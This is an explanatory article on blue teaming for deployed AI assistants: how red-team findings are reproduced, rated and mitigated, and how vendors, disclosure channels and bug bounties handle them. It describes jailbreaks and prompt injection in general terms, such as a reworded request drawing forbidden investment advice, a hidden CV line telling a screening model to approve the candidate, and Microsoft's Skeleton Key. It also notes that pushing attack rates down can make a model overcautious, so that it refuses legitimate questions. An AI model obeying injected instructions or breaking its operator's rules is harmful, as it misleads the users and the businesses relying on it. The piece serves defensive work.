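# Blue teaming as a service: turning red-team findings into fixes for deployed AI models

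## Why finding a weakness is not the same as fixing it

In AI, blue teaming means defending a system while people are using it. Much of this work begins when a red team (people or programs that attack the system, with permission, to find its weaknesses) hands over a finding, which is a documented weakness together with the inputs that trigger it and the output it produces. The blue team then has to come up with a mitigation, a change that makes the weakness harder to exploit or less harmful but may not remove it. Some companies do this work for their own products, and others pay a firm to do it.

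For example, a bank might run a customer-service assistant on its website using a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. The bank forbids the assistant to recommend particular investments, and it declines when a customer asks for a recommendation outright. A red-team tester rewords the request, and the assistant names a fund and suggests how much of the customer's savings to put into it. The tester saves the exchange and files a report.

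The bank now knows one input and one output. It does not know how often that input would produce that output, since an LLM chooses its words partly by chance and may refuse the same request a minute later. It also does not know why this wording worked when the plain one failed, which other wordings would work, or what change would stop them all. The bank could quickly block the tester's exact sentence, but a customer who changed four words of it would still get the recommendation.

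Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, met the same difficulty. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) write that a tester who finds a prompt with a harmful response still doesn't know how likely that response is, why it occurred, or what else might produce it. They add that people disagree about what counts as harm, a problem the bank would soon run into as well. For example, if the assistant explains what an index fund is and mentions that many savers like them, people might disagree about whether it has recommended an investment. Somebody has to write a policy detailed enough to settle that before anyone can call the behaviour a weakness.

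### Red, blue and purple

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours in "red team" and "blue team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computing in the 1980s, when it used red teams to test the security of classified systems.

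Official definitions in computer security still describe a contest. *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a red team that imitates an adversary to improve the defence, partly by showing what works for the defenders. The blue team defends against real or mock attacks over a significant period, while a neutral "white team" referees. NIST's *blue team* entry also includes a definition closer to the bank's needs, in which the team examines a customer's network and supplies "mitigation techniques to customers" who want an independent review. This kind of blue team often works alone or before a red team is brought in.

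Purple teaming means that the red and blue teams work together. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs simulated attacks on large banks and other financial firms, gives an example of how this works. The blue team must not know that a test is under way, because defenders who expect an attack are more alert. The active attack should last at least twelve weeks. Afterwards, the testers and the blue team read each other's reports, replay the attack, and hold a purple-team exercise in which they can try scenarios that the testers did not finish. Microsoft uses the term slightly differently for AI products, to mean repeated rounds of red teaming, measurement and mitigation.

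In AI, the blue team's job has shifted somewhat from watching for intruders toward changing the system that the red team broke. The two teams are often different people in different departments. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that at Microsoft the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to develop mitigations. This division of labour is sensible, but the person who understands the attack best may have no hand in the fix, and whatever the tester leaves out of the report is lost unless someone goes back to ask.

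### Two kinds of attack, and the layers they pass through

The tester used a jailbreak on the bank's assistant. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, the mechanisms meant to stop misuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker instead hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has an LLM score job applications. A candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it, without ever accessing the recruiter's system.

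People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about LLMs, argues in a post that they are different. Real Python, a programming site, notes that OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of security risks, classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The distinction is useful to defenders. A bank whose model is jailbroken can warn or cut off the user who did it. If the model followed a hidden instruction instead, the user may be the victim, and suspending the account would punish the wrong person.

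Either attack has to get through several layers, and the bank could make a change at any of them. The customer first logs in, which tells the bank who is asking and lets it set limits. The message may then go through an input classifier, a smaller model or probe that checks text and can block it. Next is the system prompt, the instructions that the bank's developers place before every conversation, which probably include the rule about investments. The model itself has been trained to refuse certain requests, usually by the company that built it, and the bank may have little control over that training. The model may also have tools, which are programs it can call to do things like look up a balance or open a complaint. An output classifier checks the reply before the customer sees it. The bank also monitors the whole system by logging conversations and tool calls, which staff or software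 search for signs of an attack.

A sound design can still fail in implementation. CX Today's *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* describes a train company's support assistant that filtered messages before they reached the model, checked replies before showing them, and gave each message a unique identifier. Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners nonetheless found four flaws, all familiar web weaknesses that the LLM made worse. The company's servers did not consistently enforce the controls. According to TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*, the chatbot properly validated only the most recent messages in a conversation. Eurostar told the press that it had since mitigated the flaws and that customer data was never at risk. Retraining the model could not have fixed these flaws, because they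 were in the code around it.

### A bug has an address

Quite a few findings against AI products are ordinary software bugs. In one of Microsoft's cases, an AI video-processing service relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video component. An attacker could upload a specially made file and make the server send requests to internal systems that outsiders should never reach. The fix was to update FFmpeg and move it into an isolated environment with no network access. The fault was in a known place, a corrected version existed, and anyone could check which version was running.

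*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) suggests that the case is typical. It reports that most vulnerabilities that look specific to LLMs are conventional ones, such as faulty authentication. The study separated these from the flaws that an attacker can exploit only through an LLM, and had AI coding agents try to repair both kinds. Across 20 combinations of agent and model, first attempts succeeded less often on the LLM-dependent flaws, by an average of 10.8%. The gap is modest, but both kinds of flaw were in software, so the agents had code to edit.

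The bank's finding is harder to fix because there may be no code to edit. An LLM's behaviour comes from billions of parameters, numbers that training has adjusted together, and no particular group of them holds the rule about investments. The tester found a tendency that appears only some of the time and under some wordings, so even rerunning the prompt, the simplest check a software engineer would make, is unreliable. If a prompt gets the forbidden answer in one run out of twenty, a colleague who tries it twenty times has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of seeing nothing wrong, and might well then close the ticket.

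The other difficulty is that the same attack can be worded in many ways. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) notes that defences depend on someone identifying the attacks beforehand. It gives the example of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which was vulnerable to attacks in languages with little training data because its safety training had not covered them. An engineer who had tested a long list of English rewordings would have missed this weakness.

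David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a software weakness nearly 30 years old. SQL injection occurs when a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, which lets an attacker type something that the database executes as part of the command. The parameterised query removes the cause by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database can never treat the text as an instruction. An LLM has no such separation, because it receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words) from which it predicts the next. Developers can mark some of the text as data, or train the model to give it less weight, and both help. Blocking known bad phrases helps much less, because an attacker can keep rephrasing. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that designers should assume someone can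 confuse the model and should limit what it can do when that happens.

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *Patching LLMs Like Software* that developers can patch models between major releases much as vendors patch programs. Their patch is a short learned prefix added before every input, which steers the model toward the behaviour of a safer reference model. For LLaMA-2, it adds only 0.003% to the number of parameters. They report improvements on toxic language, bias and the refusal of harmful requests comparable to those of models with stronger safety training. This addresses the complaint that new versions are expensive and infrequent. The prefix can be delivered much like a software patch, but it makes bad outputs rarer without removing a fault that anyone has located, and someone must already have the safer model for it to imitate.

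In *ARES* (2026), an automated system attacked a model and then repaired it. A second round of attacks found weaknesses at a rate of 4.3%, down from 63.5% before the repair. Those rates apply to the kind of attack ARES itself mounts. The remaining failures tended to be ambiguous cases, where people could reasonably disagree about whether an answer was helpful or harmful. According to the paper, pushing the rate lower usually makes a model overcautious, so that it turns away people with legitimate questions. A bank's assistant, for example, would refuse to explain what an index fund is.

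Software engineers also have trouble fixing vulnerabilities as fast as they are found. *SoK* (November 2026), a review of how LLMs are changing the search for software vulnerabilities, lists "remediation at the pace of discovery" among the field's open problems. Even a good patch carries a risk, since attackers can study its published code and build an attack on everyone who has not yet installed it. But software engineers have a way to tell that a given bug is gone, which the bank mostly lacks.

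### What defenders aim for instead

If a defender cannot be certain of removing a weakness, they need another goal. Bullwinkel and colleagues borrow one from the economics of computer security, which is to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. They cite theoretical and experimental work indicating that, for any output a model has some chance of producing, a long enough prompt exists that will draw it out. Safety training therefore makes jailbreaks harder but not impossible, and in January 2025 they judged the cost of jailbreaking most models to be low. How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. A customer who wants a free investment tip may give up after five minutes, while a fraudster who hopes to reach other people's accounts might spend weeks, so a mitigation that is ample against the customer could be nearly useless against the fraudster.

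Teams can make a system harder to attack through a break-fix cycle, in which they attack it, mitigate the weaknesses they find, and attack again until it withstands a wide range of attempts. Microsoft used this method on its Phi-3 language models. One round is rarely enough, partly because a mitigation can introduce a new risk.

Bullwinkel and colleagues expect prompt injections to follow the same course as buffer overflows, a class of memory error that was widespread in the early 2000s and that better software design has since largely contained. David C's argument gives a reason to doubt this, because defences against buffer overflows work by enforcing a boundary between data and instructions that LLMs lack. Bullwinkel and colleagues may still prove right, but probably only if designers restrict what the systems around the model can do.

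Google's red teams have reported similar difficulties. Fabian and Crisp (2023), in *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, conceded that some attacks "may not have simple fixes" and recommended layering several defences, particularly against prompt attacks. Daniel Fabian, the head of Google's red teams, told Help Net Security in *Google's AI Red Team* that his team works with internal researchers on new approaches to such findings. In the meantime, he said, older measures such as restricting access and validating inputs and outputs often reduce the risk. Google also applies the lessons to every product that could benefit, and does not launch a feature if it cannot do so safely. Holding back a feature is harder for a company whose assistant is already serving customers, because it would have to withdraw something they already use.

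By 2026 Fabian was comparing attacks on AI to social engineering, which means talking a person into something they should not do. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) add in *How Google Does It* that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only once a model is part of a product and can act or see sensitive information. Testing the model alone would therefore miss most of them. This is also useful to a blue team, because a company can change the model's permissions and tools without understanding why an attack worked.

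Red-team findings help only if the organisation acts on them. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each issue, rank it by risk, mitigate it, and verify that the fix has not caused new problems. Without that loop, they write, red teaming is "merely a performative exercise". They argue this without counting how many findings go unfixed. They also allow that an organisation need not address every risk its red team identifies. Leaving a weakness in place can be reasonable if someone has made a deliberate decision to accept it.

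### The steps from report to fix

For the bank's finding, the work would run roughly as follows.

1. Report. The tester hands over the full conversation, the version of the assistant, the date and the rule that the answer broke.
2. Reproduction. The blue team runs the same prompt many times and counts the failures, then tries variations to see how far the weakness extends.
3. Rating. Someone judges how much harm the answer could do, how easily a customer could get it, and how soon the bank must act.
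4. Choice of layer. The team decides where to intervene. It might reword the system prompt, add an output classifier for investment advice, or ask the model's developer for further training. Had the finding involved a tool, cutting the tool's permissions might be the better choice.
5. Change. Engineers build the mitigation on a copy of the system, away from customers.
6. Test. The team reruns the original attack along with fresh ones, and also a set of harmless questions about savings, to find out whether the assistant now refuses those as well.
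7. Release. The bank puts the change into service, perhaps for a small share of customers at first, and keeps the old version ready in case something goes wrong.
8. Watch. Staff search the logs for new wordings that get through. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a run of failed attempts may be the first sign of one. A wording that succeeds becomes a new finding, and the team starts again with the report.

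## What a mitigation service does

If the bank has nobody who can take its finding through those eight steps, it can hire a firm. Searching for "blue teaming as a service" may not turn one up, because the phrase is a loose description rather than a standard term. TELUS Digital, a technology-services company, uses similar language. In *AI blue teaming to protect against jailbreaks*, its data scientist Rathgeb defines blue teaming as "verifying and fixing security measures" and offers the company's help with it. Most firms sell the work as remediation (fixing what a test found), guardrails (filters and rules around a model), runtime protection (guardrails that act while the system is in use) or managed detection (watching a customer's systems for attacks and responding to them). A customer should ask what each service includes, since a guardrails product may not come with anyone to investigate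 a finding.

A red-team engagement by itself ends with a report. For example, the OECD's catalogue entry *AI red team service* describes a provider that examines a system from design through to operation, then reports the likely attacks and "actionable approaches for resolution". Even with this advice, the customer has to build the fix, test it and keep it working. In its sales pitch, the security consultancy Trail of Bits says, "Most pen-test firms hand you a PDF and walk away." Its *AI/ML Security and Safety* supports this claim with a comparison of what large application-security firms normally delivered as of May 2026. According to Trail of Bits, they only sometimes supplied a runnable demonstration of each flaw, and only sometimes retested the fix.

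### An engagement from start to finish

The provider and the customer first agree on scope. Mindgard's *What is AI Red Teaming?* (2026), a guide from a British testing company, lists what a red team should settle beforehand: which system it will test, what the system is for and what needs protecting, where attacks could come from, and what measurable result would count as success. A blue team needs the same answers. The bank's threat model (a description of who might attack and how) might include a customer seeking free advice and leave out a dishonest employee. The bank's measure of success needs two limits, one on how often the assistant recommends a fund and one on how many ordinary savings questions it refuses. With only the first limit, the provider could succeed by blocking every message about money.

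At the end of this stage, the bank has a written scope and perhaps an inventory of its AI systems. SecurView, which sells a managed service built on a Cisco security product, promises in *AI Security & Governance* to list all of a client's AI models, applications and agents (models that carry out tasks by using tools). A red-team report would normally cover only the system the client asked about.

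Next the bank decides how much the provider may see. With access only to the API, the interface through which programs send the assistant messages and receive replies, the provider can count failures but cannot tell whether the system prompt forbids recommendations clearly, vaguely or not at all. If it also has the system prompt, it can rewrite the rule. With the logs, it can check whether real customers have already used the tester's wording, and it can collect harmless questions for later tests. Access to the weights, the model's parameters, would let it retrain the model, but the bank does not have them. Some services need very little access. Mindgard's *Find and Mitigate an LLM Jailbreak* describes a test that uses only the model's web address and a copy of the system prompt.

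The provider then has to put the finding into a form it can work on. Microsoft (2024) published a scheme that links four parts of a finding: the system, the harm, the technique and the mitigation. For the bank, the system would be the savings assistant, the harm would be unauthorised investment advice, and the technique would be a reworded request. The mitigation would still be blank. Automated products mostly avoid this stage by starting from their own tests. For example, the suggested fixes in Palo Alto Networks' *Remediation Recommendations for AI Red Teaming Risk Assessment* appear in reports from the company's own scans. A bank with another firm's report would probably have to reproduce the finding inside the product before it got any suggestions.

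Turning a red-team finding into a fix takes two kinds of knowledge that rarely belong to the same person. Airia's *How to turn AI red teaming results into better enterprise AI guardrails*, a vendor's blog post, says that security staff can judge how serious a finding is but often can't specify how to configure a filter against it, while engineers can. Some vendors automate this step. The interface described in Enkrypt AI's *Generate a guardrail and policy for risk mitigation based on summary* takes in red-team results and returns a new system prompt with rules for the risks they revealed.

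Mindgard's walkthrough suggests that a new system prompt would probably reduce the bank's risk but not be enough on its own. The company tested a medical assistant, found a jailbreak, and reworded the system prompt to discourage answers to hypothetical questions. A second test showed a lower risk from that attack. But Mindgard calls defence by prompt alone "an unwinnable arms race", useful mainly when a threat is immediate, and it finally switched to a version of the model hardened against such attacks. Mindgard deliberately chose a vulnerable model and a weak prompt, so the walkthrough illustrates the procedure but is not evidence of how well it works on a better-built product.

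After a consultancy's engagement, the customer's own engineers usually put the change into service, while a filter vendor can make the change in a product the customer already runs. Red Hat's *F5 AI Guardrails quickstart* describes degrees of enforcement, so a customer does not have to choose between "fully locked down" and "unprotected" on the first day. The bank might spend a week recording what a new filter would have blocked, then review the results before letting it block anything. Later updates can also overwrite earlier decisions. Promptfoo, a company whose software tests AI applications, addresses this by keeping the rules a customer wrote by hand whenever it regenerates a filter from new test failures. For example, a rule the bank had written to allow general explanations of index funds would stay in place after an update.

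Retesting comes next, and Trail of Bits includes it in every engagement. Customers can keep using Mindgard's tool to test automatically before each release and block any release whose risk score exceeds a limit they set, such as 50. A low score means only that Mindgard's attacks had little success.

A service can also continue for as long as the assistant is in use. Check Point's *Automated Red Teaming for AI* offers to replay stored attacks after every model update, prompt change or new capability. SecurView holds quarterly reviews and sells optional round-the-clock monitoring. This continuing work is the biggest difference between a service and a report, which describes the system as it was when it was tested. If the developer replaces the model in March, a report from January may no longer be accurate for the bank's assistant.

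### Who can fix what

A provider can change only what its customer controls. The bank rents its model through an API from the company that trained it. Another bank might download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the parameters) and run it on its own servers.

| Change | Company renting a model through an API | Developer of the model | Host of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
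| Reword the system prompt | Yes | Only in its own products | Yes |
| Add input or output filters | Yes, around its own product | Yes, for everyone who uses its API | Yes |
| Restrict tools and permissions | Yes | Only in its own products | Yes |
| Log and monitor use | Yes, for its own users | Yes, for traffic through its API | Yes |
| Retrain the model | No | Yes | Yes, on its own copy |
| Move to a different model | Yes | Can release a new version | Yes |

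This limits what the bank can buy. Mindgard's lasting remedies were to retrain the model or choose another, and a company that rents its model can only do the second. Some developers let customers fine-tune a copy (train it a little further on their own examples), but the developer runs the training and decides what it allows. Otherwise the bank can report the weakness to the developer and wait. The developer would have everyone else's reports to consider too, but if it retrains the model, every customer benefits.

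The host of an open-weight model has the most options and the most work. Nobody else will retrain its copy, and if the original developer publishes a safer version, the host benefits only after installing it and retesting its own product.

### Who provides it

Security consultancies sell their staff's time. Trail of Bits puts cryptographers and application-security engineers on each AI project alongside machine-learning researchers because, it says, a review by one kind of specialist misses failures where the parts of a system interact. It gives the client test programs to run after the engagement ends. Its public AI work consists of only two assessments from 2023, which took six person-weeks in total, but much of a consultancy's work is confidential. TELUS Digital and SecurView also sell staff time, SecurView mostly to set up and run another company's product.

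Other vendors sell the attacks and the filters together. Cisco advertises guardrails that are automatically configured for the weaknesses its own tests find in each model. SPLX, a testing start-up, announced a generator that it says turns test results into filter policies in "just a few clicks". F5, best known for equipment that manages web traffic, sells AI Red Team and AI Guardrails, and feeds the first product's findings into the second.

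Platforms on which companies build and run AI applications have begun to include the same tools. *Building trust through AI red teaming*, from the software company Red Hat, describes combining garak, an open-source scanner from the chipmaker NVIDIA, with NVIDIA's filters. A customer can start the process with a single API call, although attack testing was still a preview feature. Microsoft and Amazon also sell filters alongside the models they host on their clouds. These built-in tools are convenient for a company that already runs its assistant on the platform, but less so if it might want to leave.

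The developers' in-house teams do not normally work for outside clients, but everyone who rents a model depends on them to retrain it. At Microsoft and Google, these teams work from the findings of internal red teams. OpenAI has also given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4, so its own staff have some time to act on the results before release.

Several of those outside testers are non-profits or government bodies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK governments' AI institutes and the non-profit METR among the organisations that had checked its models for serious risks. Such testers can report problems to a developer and advise on them, but the developer decides what to change. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, agreed in November 2026 to spend six weeks on site at OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing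 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will review how well the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception, then report to the company and the public.

The developer also sets most of the terms. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix a finding before anyone publishes it. This is reasonable because a published weakness can help attackers until it is fixed. Access is more contentious. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive. Testers who cannot see how a safeguard works can still show that it fails, but they can say less about how to repair it.

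### Who owns the products now

Many of the start-ups that built these tools now belong to larger companies. *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, by the market-research firm Forrester, counted eight big security vendors that had spent more than $2 billion on AI-security start-ups in 18 months. More deals followed in 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy Promptfoo and build its tests into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI agents in businesses. In August, Anaconda, which distributes data-science software, bought Enkrypt AI, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). In November, the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode, which tests AI systems before release, and Fiddler AI, which traces what agents do after release (Otto, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*,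 2026). As of 9 November, *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026* (2026), from the comparison site Agent Security Index, listed Promptfoo as part of OpenAI and the Dreadnode deal as not yet closed.

| Start-up | Buyer | Date | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | 2025 | $650 million | Forrester |
| Lakera | Check Point | 2025 | About $300 million | Forrester |
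| Pangea | CrowdStrike | 2025 | $260 million | Forrester |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | 2025 | About $250 million | Forrester |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | 2025 | $180 million | Forrester |
| SPLX | Zscaler | Announced November 2025 | – | Agent Security Index |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Announced March 2026 | – | OpenAI |
| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | August 2026 | – | SecurityInfoWatch |
| Fiddler AI | CrowdStrike | Agreed November 2026 | $400 million | Otto |
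| Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | Agreed November 2026 | $95 million | Otto |

Some vendors' names have disappeared through acquisitions. F5 completed its purchase of CalypsoAI in September 2025, and CalypsoAI's technology became F5's AI Guardrails and AI Red Team (F5, 2025). Mindgard, Adversa AI and Gray Swan were still independent in November 2026. HiddenLayer apparently was too, having raised $100 million two months earlier (Arghire, 2026). Consultancies may also be acquired. The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reported early talks between OpenAI and Trail of Bits.

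Prices are hard to compare. Of the six commercial testing platforms in Agent Security Index's survey, only Enkrypt AI publishes its prices, which run from a free plan to $1,499 a month, and larger contracts are negotiated. Mindgard estimates that two to six weeks of manual red teaming cost between the low five figures and the low six figures in dollars. It cites hourly rates of $59 to $84 from ZipRecruiter, a jobs site. At those rates, one tester would cost at most about $20,000 for six 40-hour weeks, so a six-figure bill implies a team of five or, more plausibly, a firm that charges far more than it pays its testers. Fixing the problems that testers find costs extra.

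### Whether to outsource

A provider with many customers sees more attacks than any one of them. If someone tries a new technique on an airline's assistant, the provider can test the bank's assistant against it the same week. F5 claims to add more than 10,000 new attack techniques to its database each month, SecurityBrief UK reported, but it is impossible to tell from that figure how many are really different or how many would work on a given product. Promptfoo builds each filter only from the failures of the application it protects and shares no generic rules between applications, according to its *Adaptive Guardrails*. The company says this minimizes false positives (harmless requests that a safeguard blocks). A provider can combine the two approaches by trying its whole collection of attacks on the bank's assistant and building filters only against those that succeed.

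The need for specialist skills is probably a better reason to outsource. Mindgard says people who know AI security are in short supply. Mindgard profits from saying so, but Forrester also describes the acquisitions as partly a race for talent. The bank may need such a person for only a few weeks a year, and would struggle to hire one on those terms.

The speed advantage is smaller than the advertising suggests. With SPLX, the bank can create a policy in a few clicks instead of writing it by hand, but it still has to decide what counts as a recommendation and check what the new filter blocks. Rathgeb had an LLM write filters from examples labelled as attacks or harmless queries, and the filters often missed attacks and blocked harmless messages. In one trial with 15 filters, he searched for the combination with the best score on a measure favouring precision, the share of blocked messages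 that really are attacks. The best combination used only three filters. Its precision was considerably higher than that of the original 15, but it caught substantially fewer attacks. A fast first draft is useful, but someone still has to choose between catching more attacks and blocking fewer harmless messages, and that choice depends on how much the bank minds annoying its customers.

The most serious objection is that one firm often sells both the testing and the fix. This gives it a reason to find problems that its own filter solves, and to test that filter leniently afterwards. Promptfoo, for example, sells its own filters while offering "independent validation" of other companies' filters. It is also now owned by OpenAI. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, argues in *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* that businesses using models from several developers may now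 see Promptfoo as biased toward OpenAI, though Sacra notes that the software still works with competitors' models.

Vendors can fairly reply that a test feeding directly into a filter loses less information than a report passed between two companies. In-house teams also have a conflict of interest, since the engineers who built the assistant usually want it released. The bank can keep most of the benefit by having one firm find and fix weaknesses and another do the final retest, ideally with attacks the first firm has not seen. It could also run some tests itself, because garak and the basic version of Promptfoo are open source. Independent tests of filter products, covered in a later section, provide another check on vendors' figures. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the rules OpenAI has adopted for its outside assessors on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off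 periods. A bank could ask for similar terms in a commercial contract.

Privacy is another concern. F5's filter logs every interaction, which helps when an auditor asks why the assistant blocked a message. But a bank's logs contain account details and complaints, and a provider that also keeps a list of attacks that work on the bank is an attractive target for thieves. One answer is to keep all of this data on the bank's own servers. Red Hat's guide describes running F5's attack-testing model inside the customer's own cluster of servers. But the more data the bank keeps to itself, the less the provider can learn from it to help other customers, and if every customer did the same, there would be little attack data to pool.

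The acquisitions make dependence on a vendor a practical worry. A new owner may rename a product, fold it into a more expensive package or lose interest in it. Forrester says customers will benefit from getting these features in security products they already use, but warns that integration takes time. It advises them to ask which features work now, which are coming, and whether the vendor will sell them separately. The bank can protect itself by keeping its own copies of the attacks that worked, its harmless test questions and its handwritten rules, in a form that another provider could use.

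It is also unclear who pays when a fix fails. Suppose the provider certifies the new filter in June and in July the assistant talks a customer into an unsuitable fund. Both the customer and the regulator will complain to the bank. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, made a similar point while promoting Fiddler's record-keeping, telling customers that "the model did it" will not satisfy a regulator or a board. Forrester recommends pressing vendors for clear service-level agreements, which are contractual promises about performance. A promise to stop 95% of attacks is much harder to enforce than one about uptime or response times, because the percentage depends on which attacks the parties agree to count. The bank could instead require the provider to respond to each new finding within a fixed number of days and to retest at the provider's expense, but the bank would still have to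 answer to its customers for any failures that remain.

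## Receiving reports and rating their severity

A blue team can start on a finding only once it has the report and knows how urgent it is. This is fairly easy for the bank, which hired the tester and can call with questions. It is harder for the company that trained the bank's model, which gets reports from strangers all over the world. A few of them have found something dangerous, but many more report minor problems, such as getting the model to swear.

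### How findings arrive

A developer's own red team usually gets to a model first and can take its findings straight to the engineers. Contracted testers also work before release. FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, tests models at this stage for many of the large developers, as do the US and UK governments' AI institutes. Government testers may get more time in future. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic has promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance what AI can do.

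After a model's release, far more people try to break it, and most of them have no contract with its developer. Some developers run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers jailbreaks. Researchers apply, and those accepted get an invitation through HackerOne, a company that hosts bounties, and must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Reports of ordinary web flaws, such as SQL injection, go through a different channel under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025). The split makes sense because different engineers fix the two kinds of problem, but some findings are hard to classify. For example, the flaws in Eurostar's chatbot were web weaknesses that the LLM made worse.

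Other people post their findings publicly. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a 2026 newsletter article, mentions Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker who claimed to have got past the safeguards of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Because attackers can see a public post as soon as the developer can, the blue team has to treat it as urgent before anyone has confirmed it. These posts also often leave out details that an engineer would need.

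Customers can also report weaknesses to the bank, but someone who got a free investment tip is unlikely to complain until the recommended fund loses value.

### What a usable report contains

Anthropic will not pay for a report to its security bounty unless the report is detailed enough to reproduce the problem. For a software bug, a list of steps may be enough. For an LLM, the blue team needs more:

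- the exact version of the model, and the date
- the settings, including the system prompt, the tools switched on, and the temperature (a number that controls how much chance enters into the choice of words)
- the full transcript from the first message, since an early turn may have set up a later failure
- the number of attempts and the number that succeeded
- the rule that the output broke.

The model version can be hard to record correctly because a product may switch models during use. The Resilient Cyber article describes how its writer's request to Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks triggered a classifier, and the product switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who missed such a switch would file the finding against the wrong model.

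The counts matter because a small sample gives only a rough estimate of how often an attack works. Suppose the bank's tester got a fund recommendation in 3 of 20 attempts. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour, is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. If the blue team later applies a fix and sees 1 success in 20, it cannot tell whether the fix had any effect. With 30 successes in 200 attempts, the rate is still 15%, but the interval narrows to between about 10% and 21%, which is precise enough to compare with a later test.

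The tester should also record how long it took to find the wording. A prompt that works half the time is more worrying if the tester found it in ten minutes than if finding it took a month of specialist work, because other people will probably find it soon.

Reports about weapons are also hard to share safely because the harmful output is the evidence. Researchers should not email instructions for making a nerve agent, but if they redact everything dangerous, the developer's experts can't judge whether the instructions would have worked. That judgment can decide whether the finding is serious, since models often give confident but wrong answers on technical subjects. The practical solution is a secure channel to a named expert, which many developers do not offer.

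### The trouble with telling a developer

Microsoft's disclosure of a jailbreak called Skeleton Key, in June 2024, is an early example of reporting between companies. The technique used several turns of conversation to get a model to give forbidden answers with a warning instead of withholding them. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, wrote in *Mitigating Skeleton Key* that the technique had worked on seven models from six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Before publishing, Microsoft told the other developers privately and added a defence to the models it managed on its cloud.

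Microsoft had business with several of those companies and knew whom to call, but independent researchers usually lack such contacts. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) gives an example. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Barton-Cooper attached screenshots, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

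Their survey of the other large developers, from August 2026, found few better options.

| Developer | Where an outsider can send a jailbreak | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | By application, with an NDA |
| Anthropic | Programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid, no NDA |
| OpenAI | Bounty for CBRN weapons | By application, with an NDA |
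| Google DeepMind | Feedback button or legal form inside the product | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Email address | No promise of a reply |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded from any disclosure programme | – |

The NDAs are broad. Anthropic's CBRN bounty forbids participants from disclosing any jailbreak outside the programme without consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a researcher whose jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may not be allowed to warn the competitor. Anthropic's cyber programme is much more open, as researchers can tell other affected developers, and can publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure on Anthropic over Fable 5's cyber abilities, since weapons jailbreaks are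 hardly less dangerous than cyber ones.

Good connections at AI developers help, but less than one might hope. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, knows people at most of the developers. In his experience, the developers listen but then dispute the finding's severity, set the timetable for a fix themselves, and never guarantee that they will act.

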